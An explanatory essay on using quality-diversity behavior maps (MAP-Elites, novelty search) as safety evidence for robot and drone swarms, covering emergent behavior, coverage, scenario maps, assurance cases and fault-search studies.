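# Behavior Maps as Assurance Evidence for Robot and Drone Swarms

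## What a behavior map is and what counts as assurance evidence

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local sensing and messages, without central control. Researchers have built or simulated swarms that survey large areas, relay radio traffic where no network exists, and store and fetch goods. Each robot runs a fairly simple program, called its controller. The group's behavior is much harder to work out because it depends on how the robots react to one another. This makes it hard to argue before deployment that the swarm will do no harm.

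A behavior map is one way to chart what a swarm can do. A search algorithm runs the swarm in simulation thousands of times, changing something between runs, and stores the resulting behaviors arranged by chosen measurements, such as how fast the robots move or how far they spread out. The researchers who devised these algorithms mostly wanted to find better designs and see the options. Treating the map as evidence of safety is a further step, and few authors have directly argued for or against it. Judging that step requires knowing how such a map is made and what safety engineers accept as evidence.

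### Swarms and emergent behavior

The standard illustration is a computer animation technique from *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987), which simulates a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path. Every bird follows the same three rules, in decreasing order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their heading and speed, and stay close to them. A bird reacts only to neighbors within a sphere around itself, and responds more strongly to closer ones. Birds that start near one another soon draw together, line up and turn as a group. The flock can split to pass on both sides of an obstacle.

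None of the three rules mentions a flock or splitting. A group-level pattern that arises from the robots' interactions and isn't contained in any single robot's rules is called an emergent behavior. It can be sensitive to details that look minor. In an earlier version of the model, the birds steered toward the center of the entire flock instead of the center of their neighbors, and a widely scattered flock rushed to its midpoint all at once. Reynolds enjoyed not knowing what a simulation would do until deadlines approached, when he complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own!" Unlike an animator, the operator of a real swarm can't discard a bad run.

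Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, put the dependence into a formula. Let U be the set of controllers that a robot's sensors, memory and motors allow, E the environment, and B the set of possible group behaviors. Then there is a function

Φ : U × E → B

that takes a controller and an environment and returns what the swarm does. Nobody can usually write Φ down. To learn its value for a given pair, one runs the simulation and looks. The problem that interests Mattson and Brown is to find all of B, meaning everything that a swarm with given hardware could do.

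This problem arises even with very simple hardware. Mattson and Brown describe earlier work by Brown and colleagues on robots with two wheels and one forward-facing sensor that detects only whether another robot is ahead. The controller consists of four numbers: a left and a right wheel speed for each of the two sensor readings. Brown and colleagues searched the space of possible controllers and sorted what they found into six group behaviors, including milling, which nobody had known robots without onboard computation could produce.

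### Searching for many behaviors instead of one

Most search algorithms look for a single best answer. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate controllers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) describe an alternative called novelty search, which they first published in 2008. It ignores the score and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier candidates. Their example is a simulated two-legged robot that should learn to walk. A conventional score might reward falling as far forward as possible, which doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling, and once there are no new ways to fall, a candidate has to stay upright for a while to do something new.

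To make this precise, the experimenter first describes each behavior by a list of numbers and defines a distance between two such lists. The novelty of a behavior x is then its mean distance to the k most similar behaviors on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest behavior, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on, and the experimenter chooses k by trial and error. The record consists of a permanent archive and the current population. If k is 3 and the three nearest behaviors lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. If the threshold for entry is 0.15, the new behavior goes into the archive, and later behaviors similar to it receive lower novelty scores.

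Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, applied novelty search to simulated swarms on two tasks, gathering in one place and sharing a single charging station. They described each run by measurements of the whole group, so that the description did not depend on the number of robots, and the search found a broad range of solutions to the same task. They also warn that visibly different behaviors can produce nearly the same measurements. The choice of measurements therefore determines which differences in behavior the search can detect.

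The archive of a novelty search is a loose behavior map, a cloud of points with no fixed boundaries. The more common form is a grid, which comes from the MAP-Elites algorithm. Mouret and Clune (2015) describe the algorithm in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. They introduced the term "illumination algorithm" for a search that looks for the best solution of every kind rather than the best overall. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* explains that this family of algorithms is also called "quality diversity".

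The user of MAP-Elites makes two choices in advance. One is a score. The other is a small set of descriptors, the measurements that serve as axes of the map. The user cuts each axis into intervals, so that the axes together form a grid of cells. The algorithm fills in a first few cells with randomly generated controllers and then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a filled cell at random and take the controller stored there.
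2. Make a copy of it with a random change, or combine it with another stored controller.
3. Simulate the swarm with the new controller and record its score.
4. Measure the descriptors of the run.
5. Find the cell to which those measurements belong.
6. If the cell is empty, store the controller there. If another controller already occupies it, keep whichever has the higher score and discard the loser.

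The search stops when the computing budget runs out, or when the map meets some condition such as a given share of filled cells.

Random controllers tend to behave alike, so if we plotted ten thousand of them, most might land near the middle of the map, and a corner cell could stay empty for a very long time. MAP-Elites can reach the corner in small steps because each newly filled cell becomes a starting point for reaching its neighbors. When Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks, MAP-Elites filled significantly more cells than random sampling, which in turn filled more than a conventional evolutionary search and a variant of novelty search. They called their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo every experiment, so the size of these differences deserves little weight.

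In another experiment, Mouret and Clune searched for simulated soft-bodied robots that travel far in ten seconds, and arranged them by how much of the available space the body filled and how much of it was stiff material. A thin strip of unusually fast robots stood out in one column of the map. All were vertical sheets one unit thick, which were fast because of some quirk of the simulator. They estimated that a conventional search might have needed hundreds or thousands of runs to find that region. The result shows both a benefit and a limitation for safety work, because the map exposed a behavior that nobody had asked for, but the behavior was an artifact of the software.

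### Swarm maps in practice, and a running example

*A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues, 2020) gives a good example of a behavior map for drones. A simulated swarm must watch an area, keep up a communication network, and locate a radio transmitter, all at the same time. These jobs conflict because watching an area requires movement, while a network works best when the drones hold their positions. Each drone moves under artificial forces that depend on its six nearest neighbors, the least visited patch of ground around it, and the estimated position of the transmitter. The MAP-Elites algorithm varies the strength and shape of these forces to build a repertoire of controllers with different trade-offs among the jobs. An operator could then switch the swarm from one stored behavior to another in flight.

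Two points in that paper matter when using such a map as evidence. The map stores too many behaviors for people to review one by one, so someone has to write software to review them. The same controller can also produce different measurements on different simulation runs, so a single lucky run can put it in a cell where it does not belong. Engebraaten and colleagues found that a moderate number of repeat simulations made the map more robust without adding too much computing time.

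A smaller case is easier to reason about. The following one is invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

Twenty patrol drones must watch a circle with a radius of 100 m. An engineer maps their behavior with two descriptors, mean distance from the circle's center and mean speed, each averaged over all drones and the whole run. The distance axis runs from 0 to 100 m in 20 bands of 5 m, with anything larger counted in the last band, and the speed axis runs from 0 to 10 m/s in 20 bands of 0.5 m/s. The resulting grid has 400 cells. The score is the share of the circle that the drones' cameras pass over. MAP-Elites runs 10,000 simulations, each with a different controller, and at the end 340 of the 400 cells hold a controller.

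Drones that spread evenly over the circle are on average about 67 m from its center, so an ordinary patrol at 4.2 m/s belongs in the cell for 65 to 70 m and 4.0 to 4.5 m/s. A tight cluster that hovers over the center belongs in the corner where both values are near zero. If two controllers fall in the ordinary patrol cell, one with a score of 0.64 and the other with 0.71, the map keeps the second and drops the first, whatever else happened during the first one's run.

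Coverage is the share of a map's cells that are filled, here 340 out of 400, or 85%. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty either because no controller can produce that combination of measurements or because the search failed to find one that can. The patrol map probably has some cells that no controller can fill. Suppose the drones have the limits that Engebraaten and colleagues gave theirs, a top speed of 10 m/s and a maximum acceleration a of 1 m/s². The tightest turn at speed v has a radius of v²/a, which is about 90 m at 9.5 m/s. A drone flying that fast cannot stay within 5 m of the center, so the cell for that combination will stay empty however long the search runs.

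For this reason, Mouret and Clune instead define coverage as the number of filled cells divided by the number that could be filled. They don't know the second number, so they approximate it by counting every cell that any run of any algorithm has filled. If longer searches of the patrol swarm filled another 20 cells, the original map's coverage would be 340 out of 360, about 94%, though its contents would not have changed. Here, "coverage" without qualification means the filled share of all cells, which needs no such estimate. Both figures count filled cells, and neither shows by itself how many dangers the search has missed.

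The search effort behind a coverage figure varies widely. The patrol example allows an average of 25 runs per cell. By contrast, *Rapidly adapting robot swarms with Swarm Map-based Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) describes a foraging swarm of six robots for which MAP-Elites ran 20,000 generations of 500 controllers each, or ten million evaluations.

### Controller maps and scenario maps

The patrol example varies the controller from run to run and keeps the environment fixed. A search can also keep the controller fixed and vary the environment, since the function Φ takes both as inputs.

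A controller map is a behavior map made by varying the controller. The repertoire of Engebraaten and colleagues and the patrol map are both controller maps. A scenario map holds the controller fixed and varies environments, faults or opponents. For the patrol swarm, the engineer would choose one controller and let the search vary the wind, the number of failed radios and the path of an intruder. The score would probably change too. The engineer might reward a small gap between the two closest drones instead of good camera coverage, so that each cell keeps the scenario the search found that came closest to a collision.

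Neither name is standard. The second arrangement has a parallel outside robotics: Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists the use of MAP-Elites to find adversarial prompts for Llama 3, a language model from Meta. There too, the system under test stays fixed while the search varies what it is tested on.

The difference matters for safety. If a controller map of the patrol swarm contains a cell in which drones collide, it shows that the hardware can produce collisions under *some* program, but not that the program the operator intends to load will produce them. A collision in a scenario map shows that the intended program itself can produce collisions, under conditions the engineer can name. The difference is smaller if the swarm carries the whole map on board and switches among the stored controllers, as Engebraaten and colleagues propose, because the swarm might then use any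 of them.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The international standard for software engineering vocabulary defines assurance as the planned and systematic activities that give "adequate confidence that an entity will fulfil requirements for quality." Safety engineers can present the result as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Those conditions are called the system's operating envelope. A hazard is a behavior or state of the swarm that can lead to harm.

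Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) include the standard's definition in *AERoS*, which applies the idea to swarms. They observe that existing robot safety standards deal with individual robots and leave out properties that arise only at the group level. They propose a six-stage process, from setting the scope to deployment. Each stage produces documents and test results, which engineers use to fill in a template that links safety claims to their evidence. The completed templates together make up the safety case.

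Abeywickrama and colleagues' test case is a swarm that runs a public cloakroom, where robots carry jackets to and from storage at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. One hazard is that the robots block a critical path. The engineers derive numerical requirements from hazards like this. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery site at any time. The swarm must have fewer than one collision at more than 0.5 m/s in a day of faultless operation. If communication fails completely in a tenth of the robots, such collisions must increase by less than 0.1%. The team checked nearly all of its requirements in a simulation of its 4 by 4 m laboratory, and left a worked example of the entire process for later.

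They do not discuss behavior maps. Their process includes listing hazards near the start and logging test results near the end, and a map could plausibly contribute to either step.

The map could not serve as the whole case. For example, the claim might be that the patrol drones never leave their circle in winds of up to 8 m/s, and the evidence might be a scenario map of 10,000 runs in which no drone left. Connecting the two requires an argument that four things are true, any of which could be false even if the map were flawless: that the simulated drones fly like the real ones, that the measurements would have registered a departure, that the search covered enough conditions, and that the actual weather and mission will resemble those conditions.

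How much argument the evidence needs depends on the claim, and people discussing swarm safety can easily switch between claims of very different strength.

The easiest claim to support is that a hazard exists, because a single run is enough. If two drones collide in run 7,312, then drones in the simulated swarm can collide, regardless of the 60 empty cells. Real drones might not do the same, but the engineer now has a specific situation to reproduce in a flight test.

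The claim that no hazard exists anywhere in the operating envelope covers every wind, every starting position and every combination of faults. These vary continuously, so 10,000 runs without incident still leave infinitely many situations untried. Even a filled cell does not establish that its own small region is free of hazards, because, as Mouret and Clune point out, a great many different solutions can map to the same cell, and the map shows only one of them. To support the claim, an engineer needs more than the runs, such as a mathematical proof or a good reason to think that similar situations always have similar outcomes.

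Regulators and engineers often settle for a claim about frequency: the hazard is rarer than some stated rate. The cloakroom's limit on collisions per day has this form. It is weaker than a claim of total absence, and ordinary statistics can support it, provided that the test conditions occur in the same proportions as they will in use. With 10,000 independent runs drawn in this way and no collision in any of them, an engineer could say with 95% confidence that the chance of a collision is below about 0.03% per run. (The figure is the value of p for which (1 − p) to the power of 10,000 equals 0.05.)

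The runs behind a behavior map do not meet that proviso. MAP-Elites picks its starting points evenly from the filled cells, however common those behaviors would be in practice, and keeps adding unusual behaviors to the map. If 17 of the 340 stored runs in a scenario map contain a collision, 5% of the filled cells contain one. The chance of a collision on an ordinary patrol could be far lower than 5%, or higher, and the map alone is not enough to tell which.

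## The case that mapping reveals dangerous behavior before fielding

One bad run proves that a simulated swarm can do harm, and the case for mapping starts there. It doesn't require proof that a swarm is safe. It requires only that a behavior map turn up dangers that developers would otherwise meet in the field. At its strongest, the case runs as follows:

1. Nobody can read a swarm's group behavior off the rules that its robots follow, so someone has to run the swarm and watch.
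2. Tests that people pick by hand mostly check for dangers that those people already expect.
3. Illumination, the search for many different behaviors instead of one best solution, rewards behavior that nobody expected, and some of that behavior will be dangerous.
4. Finding a danger in simulation costs much less than meeting it in the field.

If all four hold, developers should map a swarm before they field it, and reviewers should treat the dangers on the map as evidence.

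None of the works discussed here makes this safety claim outright. The case is a reconstruction from research intended to discover behaviors, design controllers, or give operators a choice.

### Why the rules do not show the behavior

The claim that group behavior can't be inferred from the rules is the least disputed of the four. Abeywickrama and colleagues doubt that the process assumed in existing safety standards, which runs from requirements through design to testing, suits systems with emergent behavior. They add that engineers may struggle to separate events and causes when one robot's fault spreads through its neighbors and becomes a hazard for the whole swarm.

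Trying every possible program is impractical. The Kilobot, a small and popular research robot, has 32 kilobytes of program memory, which can hold 2 to the power of 262,144 different contents, though most of them wouldn't be working programs. Even a controller with only four numbers has 100 million combinations if an engineer tries 100 values for each.

This claim, however, is about what engineers can do today. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) calls for a single mathematical framework that describes how local interactions produce group behavior and how one pattern turns into another. If such a framework worked for realistic swarms, engineers could calculate some of what they now have to find by trial when they build a map.

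### What a list of tests leaves out

Abeywickrama and colleagues derived tests for the cloakroom swarm by turning hazards into numerical limits, which an expert in safety-critical systems then reviewed. One published limit requires robots to stay below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a guest, and another allows them to come within 2 m of a person fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds.

In a hypothetical case, twenty robots circle a guest at a distance of 2.5 m and a speed of 0.2 m/s. They satisfy all of those limits because they move slowly enough, keep their distance, and never stop or collide. Yet they enclose the guest in a moving ring, with a robot about every 80 cm. A team that tested each requirement separately could miss this behavior because no requirement covers encirclement.

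Random starting positions and random faults also produce situations that nobody picked, and Abeywickrama and colleagues already ask for varied tests in varied environments. The case for behavior maps therefore also depends on the claim that searching for unusual behavior finds dangers that ordinary variation would miss.

### What a search without a goal found

The main evidence for that claim comes from *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities* (2018), by Brown, Turner and colleagues, who did the work at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York. They asked what behaviors a swarm with given hardware could produce, whereas swarm researchers usually ask which rules will produce a behavior they want, or what behavior given rules will produce.

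They simulated 30 of their two-wheeled, one-sensor robots in a walled square, 50 robot diameters on a side. Five descriptors summarized the group's behavior over the last 100 time steps:

- the robots' average speed
- their scatter around the group's center
- how much their distances from the center varied
- their angular momentum about the center
- their rotation as a group, which is angular momentum with the distance from the center left out

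Novelty search then rewarded each controller for its distance from the 15 most similar behaviors on record. After 100 generations of 100 controllers, the archive held 8,020 results. (The total falls short of 10,000 because the most novel controllers carried over from one generation to the next.)

The team compressed the archive's five measurements into two dimensions, divided the points into clusters, and looked at the most central behavior in each cluster. They repeated this with two to ten clusters and found six kinds of behavior. In one, the robots drove in circles on their own. In the other five, they moved as a group: they gathered together, formed an evenly spaced rotating ring, spread apart, slid along the walls, or milled around after one another without settling into a ring. Spreading apart, following walls, and milling were new for robots with a single one-bit sensor.

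The history of the rotating ring is perhaps the paper's best argument for mapping. Gauci and colleagues had found the ring earlier, while searching for controllers that make robots gather, and had treated it as a dead end. Brown and colleagues searched without a goal, so they counted the same behavior as a discovery. A developer looking for good patrol controllers could easily discard a dangerous behavior as a failed attempt at patrolling.

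Still, Brown and colleagues did not define any hazards, so their work does not show which unexpected behaviors are dangerous. They expected their method to help scientists who study animal groups and engineers who design swarms. Whether a pattern is dangerous depends on the job. Drones that gather may collide, and drones that spread apart may lose radio contact. The search does not identify which behaviors are dangerous, so somebody has to judge each one.

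Two gaps in the experiment also weaken it as support for a safety argument. Brown and colleagues didn't compare their search with random sampling, so it is unclear how many of the five patterns they would have found by testing 8,020 random controllers. And when they applied a second clustering method to the same archive, that method selected several variants of the rotating ring but missed milling. Clustering could likewise miss a dangerous behavior in the archive, so the reviewer would never see it.

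Later work suggests that the first search missed a few behaviors. Mattson and Brown replaced the five hand-chosen descriptors with measurements that a neural network learned from images of the robots' paths, after a person had sorted some of the images by type. On the same one-sensor robots, their method found on average 3% more behaviors than the older one. On robots with two sensors, it found 19% more, and it found two behaviors that nobody had reported. Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023), in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, studied swarms whose robots do not all behave alike. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, have the most ambitious aim so far, which is to find the "complete set" of emergent behaviors that a given group of real robots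 can show.

All of these studies were meant to discover new patterns. To save computing time, Mattson and Brown skip controllers they expect to be uninteresting: those whose robots move very slowly, stay near where they started, or ignore one another. This is sensible for discovery, but a safety engineer would want to include some of those controllers, because robots that stand still in a passage are one of the hazards in the cloakroom.

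### A map for drones with three jobs

The drone map by Engebraaten and colleagues is closer to something a military might field. The researchers worked at the University of Oslo, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the US Naval Postgraduate School, and they set the simulated drones' speed and acceleration limits after real flight tests.

The map has one axis for each of the swarm's jobs. The first measures how often the drones visit a typical patch of ground. The second measures the area over which the largest connected group of drones provides a network, and the third measures how much the swarm's estimates of the transmitter's position vary. The axes are divided into 10, 100 and 10 intervals, which gives 10,000 cells. Each search tried 40,000 controllers and simulated each of them five times. Eight separate searches filled an average of 2,031 cells each, or 20.3% of the map.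 Some of the remaining cells are probably impossible to fill because the jobs conflict.

Engebraaten and colleagues then tested how reliable such maps are. They made maps with one, five or ten simulations per controller, simulated every stored controller another 100 times, and re-sorted the controllers by their average measurements.

| Simulations per controller during the search | Filled cells in the original map | Filled cells after 100 new simulations of each controller |
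|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 |
| 10 | 1,841 | 743 |

Many controllers that had seemed different turned out to belong in the same cell. A reviewer who relied on the first map would have counted about four times as many behaviors as remained after the repeat simulations. The later figures are probably too low, since the repeat simulations did not include a new search to refill the emptied cells.

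A shrinking map is less of a problem for finding dangers than for counting behaviors, because a near miss in one simulated run out of 100 still happened. But averaging the runs can hide it, so an engineer who wants the map to reveal rare accidents has to keep the worst run for each controller as well as the mean.

Two episodes in this work come close to what the case for mapping predicts. In earlier experiments, the team had measured exploration by the average number of visits per patch of ground, and the search produced drones that shuttled back and forth between two patches. With 100 patches and 500 visits, the average is 5 whether the drones spread their visits evenly or spend all of them on two patches. The median is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the team switched to the median. A high-scoring swarm that leaves 98 patches unwatched is a failure one would want to find before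 relying on it for surveillance, and the team found it in simulation.

The other episode occurred when the simulated swarm switched behaviors. The team picked 16 behaviors from the edges of the combined map, which allow 240 possible switches, and plotted four of those switches, each averaged over 1,000 simulations. In one of the four, network coverage jumped briefly after the switch. Engebraaten and colleagues think the drones probably bunched together for a moment on the way to their new positions. They mention this only to explain the jump, but drones that bunch together might also collide. The map doesn't show this risk because each cell describes a sustained behavior, not the transition between behaviors.

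The choice of score also makes dangerous behavior harder to find. Engebraaten and colleagues rewarded controllers that exert weak forces on the drones, to avoid sudden acceleration and save battery power. The map therefore keeps these controllers and discards those that exert strong forces. This suits an operator, but an engineer looking for accidents would reverse the score. Some searches do target faults directly.

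### What it costs to look

Simulation can test a swarm in far more missions than would be practical with real flights. One drone map took about 16 hours on a computer cluster running 132 threads, or about 2,112 hours of processor time. It simulated 40,000 controllers five times each, for a total of 200,000 missions at about 38 seconds of processor time per mission. If a real flight took ten minutes, flying the same missions back to back with one swarm would take almost four years. Brown and colleagues also ruled out testing thousands of controllers on physical robots.

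A simulated danger may be an artifact of the simulator, and checking it takes time. Suppose the patrol map shows 12 suspicious behaviors, each of which needs a day of flight tests. If 11 are false alarms and the twelfth would have made two drones collide above a crowd, the 12 days were well spent. If the map shows 1,200 suspicious behaviors, nobody will test them all. Simulation is still quick in that case, but how much time it saves overall depends on whether the engineers can tell which alarms to check first.

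### Comparing designs and sharing one picture

Maps may also be worth making because they let engineers compare designs. Engebraaten and colleagues switched off one controller input at a time, made new maps, and counted the filled cells. The count fell significantly when the drones lost track of their nearest neighbor, the least visited patch nearby, or the estimated position of the transmitter. An engineer could use such a result to decide which sensors most need a backup.

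Comparing the number of behaviors in two maps only works if the maps share the same grid. An earlier version of the drone swarm had two jobs and a map of 608 behaviors, and Engebraaten and colleagues point out that adding a third job raised the number to 2,031. But the grid also grew from 1,000 cells to 10,000, so the share of cells filled fell from about 61% to 20%.

Comparing scenario maps would be more useful for safety. One patrol controller might have near misses only in winds above 7 m/s, while another has them in any wind once three radios fail. Both could have the same average number of near misses, but their maps would show that the first should be grounded when winds exceed 7 m/s.

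A map can also let the operator choose among behaviors. Only 29 numbers determine what a drone in the Norwegian swarm does, so one megabyte can hold more than 8,000 behaviors. The operator can see how much worse the swarm would do its other jobs under each one. Engebraaten and colleagues hope this will reduce micromanagement, so that a larger swarm doesn't need proportionally more operators. They also suggest a swarm could switch behaviors to cope with broken hardware or poor communication, but they leave this to future work.

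Two researchers used MAP-Elites to build a similar map for a logistics swarm. The operator states a preference, receives recommended settings, and makes the final selection. The researchers believe this reassures users that the swarm will meet their needs. This is about as close as the literature comes to treating a map as assurance, but it still falls short, since a swarm can be dangerous because it does exactly what its operator asked. The same two researchers also helped write the cloakroom safety process, which does not use behavior maps.

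The last benefit is that designers, operators and reviewers can all look at the same map. Some evidence for this comes from delivery planning, though not from swarms. Urquhart, Höhl and Hart (2021), in *Automated, Explainable Rule Extraction from MAP-Elites archives*, turned large archives of delivery plans into rules and had an end user help evaluate them. The rules could fit the data, but they also exposed mismatches between the model inside the optimizer and the one the user had in mind. With a swarm, a map could reveal before flight that the operator expects the drones to hold their positions when they lose radio contact, while the designer has programmed them to scatter.

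How well this works depends on the size of the map. *A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems* (2021) considers a map with four axes of 20 intervals each, which can hold 160,000 solutions, and questions whether choosing among so many is any easier than facing the original problem. It proposes an interactive plot that lets the user narrow down the options. As with the drone map, a safety reviewer would then see only the solutions the software selects, and would have to check how it selects them before trusting the plot.

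## The view that a map can find hazards but cannot show safety

An engineer could fully accept the case for using maps to find dangers and still object when a developer presents a map without dangers as proof that a swarm is safe. On this view, one reproducible dangerous run refutes the claim that a swarm is safe, but a search that finds no such run does not prove the claim.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

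The idea is older than swarm robotics. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) concluded that program testing can serve to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" His example was a circuit, in a machine at his university, that multiplied two whole numbers of 27 binary digits each. Checking every possible multiplication would take more than 10,000 years, because there are 2 to the power of 54 of them (about 18 quadrillion) and each takes some tens of microseconds. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases.

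His remedy was to look inside the mechanism and argue from its structure. For swarms, that is still hard to do.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to the remark. Tests do show the absence of bugs if the set of inputs is finite and someone tests all of them. Suppose the patrol simulation always gives the same result for the same inputs, and only the set of failed radios varies. Twenty radios make 1,048,576 combinations. At the speed of the Norwegian drone simulations (38 seconds of processor time per mission, on 132 threads), trying them all would take about three and a half days. If no run contained a collision, the engineer could truthfully say that no combination of failed radios causes one in this simulator, in still air, from this starting position. Adding 100 wind speeds and 100 wind directions would extend the check to almost 96 years.

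Refuting a safety claim takes some work too, because a dangerous run only suggests that the claim is false until someone has checked the run. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes an automated search of control software for small drones that returned 11 suspected faults. The paper's first author and the software's lead architect went through the flight logs together. They confirmed seven as failures in the way the software changes modes or states, and attributed an eighth to the autopilot.

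### Which map bears on which claim

The function Φ, which takes a controller and an environment and returns the swarm's behavior, makes it easier to see what each kind of map can refute. Let u₀ be the controller that the operator intends to load, O the operating envelope, and H the set of hazardous behaviors. Leaving chance variation aside, the safety claim is:

for every environment e in O, Φ(u₀, e) is not in H.

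To refute it, an engineer needs one environment e in O for which Φ(u₀, e) *is* in H.

A controller map can hardly supply a counterexample to a safety claim about u₀. If the patrol search tries 10,000 different controllers, at most one of them is u₀. Collisions in the other 9,999 runs refute only the much stronger claim that the drones can't collide no matter what program they run, which few developers would make.

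The other programs matter once somebody changes the controller. Suppose the fielded patrol controller sets the force that pushes neighboring drones apart to 0.80, and the map contains an otherwise identical controller that uses 0.74 and collides. A developer who weakens the force to save battery power could create that second controller, and so could a technician who mistypes the value. The engineer could lock the setting or require new tests after every update. But the map shows only that the safety margin is at most 0.06. The search tried only some controllers and discarded many of those, so another one might collide at 0.79.

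A scenario map varies the conditions that u₀ will meet in use, so it can supply the counterexample if the scenario lies inside the operating envelope. If the claim covers winds of up to 8 m/s, a collision in a 15 m/s wind does not refute it. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, software for planning tests of autonomous vehicles, also searches over scenarios.

### Ten robots among obstacles

In *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) tested a simulated swarm in this way. They doubted the common assumption that robot swarms are dependable by nature and found very little literature on how to test them.

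The swarm consisted of ten wheeled robots in a closed arena of 6 by 6 m. The robots had to move as a flock from the upper left corner to a light in the lower right corner. Their controller was a variant of Reynolds's flocking rules, with obstacle avoidance and goal seeking added. It stayed the same while the obstacles changed. Five numbers described each obstacle: two for position and one each for length, width and orientation. Every layout had to leave a path from start to goal so that the task was always possible.

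The search rewarded layouts in which the robots flocked badly. Wei and colleagues judged this by two measurements. For the first, imagine each robot's heading as an arrow of length 1 and take the average of the ten arrows. The length of that average is 1 if all the robots face the same way, and 0 if five face north and five face south. The second is an entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

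where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the robots in each separate cluster. (This H is a number, not the set of hazardous behaviors above.) It is 0 while the robots form one cluster and rises as they scatter. Wei and colleagues combined the two into a score from 0 for perfect flocking to 1 for total failure. A genetic algorithm, which is a kind of evolutionary search, then combined and altered the most disruptive layouts over many generations.

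They first compared 100 evolved layouts with 100 random ones to see which disrupted the flock more, and the evolved layouts scored clearly worse for flocking. This comparison favors the genetic algorithm because the 100 random layouts were drawn arbitrarily from 5,000, whereas a tester using random layouts would look at the worst of the 5,000.

The comparison of failure types is fairer, because it counts everything that each method found in 8,000 simulations. Wei and colleagues classified failures by the angle between the two groups' directions when the flock split in two, and by the groups' speeds. They used ten classes for the angle, nine of which covered angles up to 90 degrees, and two for the speeds, which gave 20 types. (The paper defines the speed classes in two slightly different ways.) The evolved layouts produced 17 types and the random layouts produced nine, all of which were among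 the 17. In these runs, a group counted as a swarm if it had at least five robots. With a minimum of three or seven, the totals changed, but the random layouts still produced no type that the evolved layouts had missed.

A team that ran only the 8,000 random layouts would have missed eight ways this swarm can split. The three types that neither method found might be impossible, or a better search might find them.

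These failures are not necessarily hazards. Wei and colleagues deliberately ignored collisions, assuming they do the robots no damage. A split may not matter for a flock crossing an empty room, but it could leave half of the patrol drones' circle unwatched.

The method is a fault search, not illumination. The genetic algorithm rewarded bad flocking but not new ways of failing, and the variety came from running 20 separate searches. However, the two speed classes and ten angle classes form a grid of 20 cells, and an engineer could use MAP-Elites to keep the most disruptive layout in each cell. On such a map, the evolved layouts would have covered 85% of the cells and the random layouts 45%.

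### Illuminating the failures of a football team

MAP-Elites has already served this purpose outside robotics. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used a variant of it in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* to look for mistakes by TiZero, a program that plays simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days and beaten earlier programs by a wide margin. Each of its ten outfield players chooses its own actions, so TiZero is more like a swarm than a single robot is, although the players get information about the whole match rather than just their surroundings.

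The method, called MADRID, leaves TiZero unchanged and varies the positions of the players and the ball at the start of a short episode. The ball's starting position determines which of 160 cells across the field the episode belongs to. Another axis holds the 51 programs used for comparison, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in programs. The full map therefore has 8,160 cells.

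The score estimates regret, the amount by which TiZero falls short of what another program achieves from the same position:

regret = V(other program against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero).

V is the average result over four repetitions, counting 1 if the first-named side scores, −1 if it concedes, and 0 if there is no goal. If the other program scores in three of its four episodes, TiZero scores in one of its four, and neither concedes, the regret is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

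On randomly chosen positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero looked at least as good as every program in the comparison. On about 90% of the positions that MADRID generated, a nominally weaker program did better. Samvelyan and colleagues describe 11 kinds of mistake. For example, TiZero passes to players who are plainly offside, shoots into its own goal, and sends a player running back and forth with the ball for no reason. It also defends badly against opponents who move slowly.

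Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether altering stored positions helps, by running a version of MADRID that kept the grid but drew every new position at random. This version kept up with MADRID early on and then fell behind. The result gives some support to the claim that illumination finds failures that random trials miss. Brown and colleagues' search for swarm behaviors had no such comparison.

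The search kept positions because TiZero performed badly in them, and some might never arise in ordinary play, so the 90% is not a failure rate in real matches. A developer could accept every example and still make the narrower claim that TiZero wins normal matches.

Regret is also an awkward score for safety work. If a position is so bad that both programs concede, V is −1 for each of them and the regret is 0. In the patrol swarm, a gust that makes the drones collide under every controller in the comparison would also score 0. Regret is sensible for improving a controller, because it points to mistakes that a better program could avoid. But a safety engineer would still want the gust on the map, so that the operator knows when to keep the drones on the ground.

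### A drone search that came back empty

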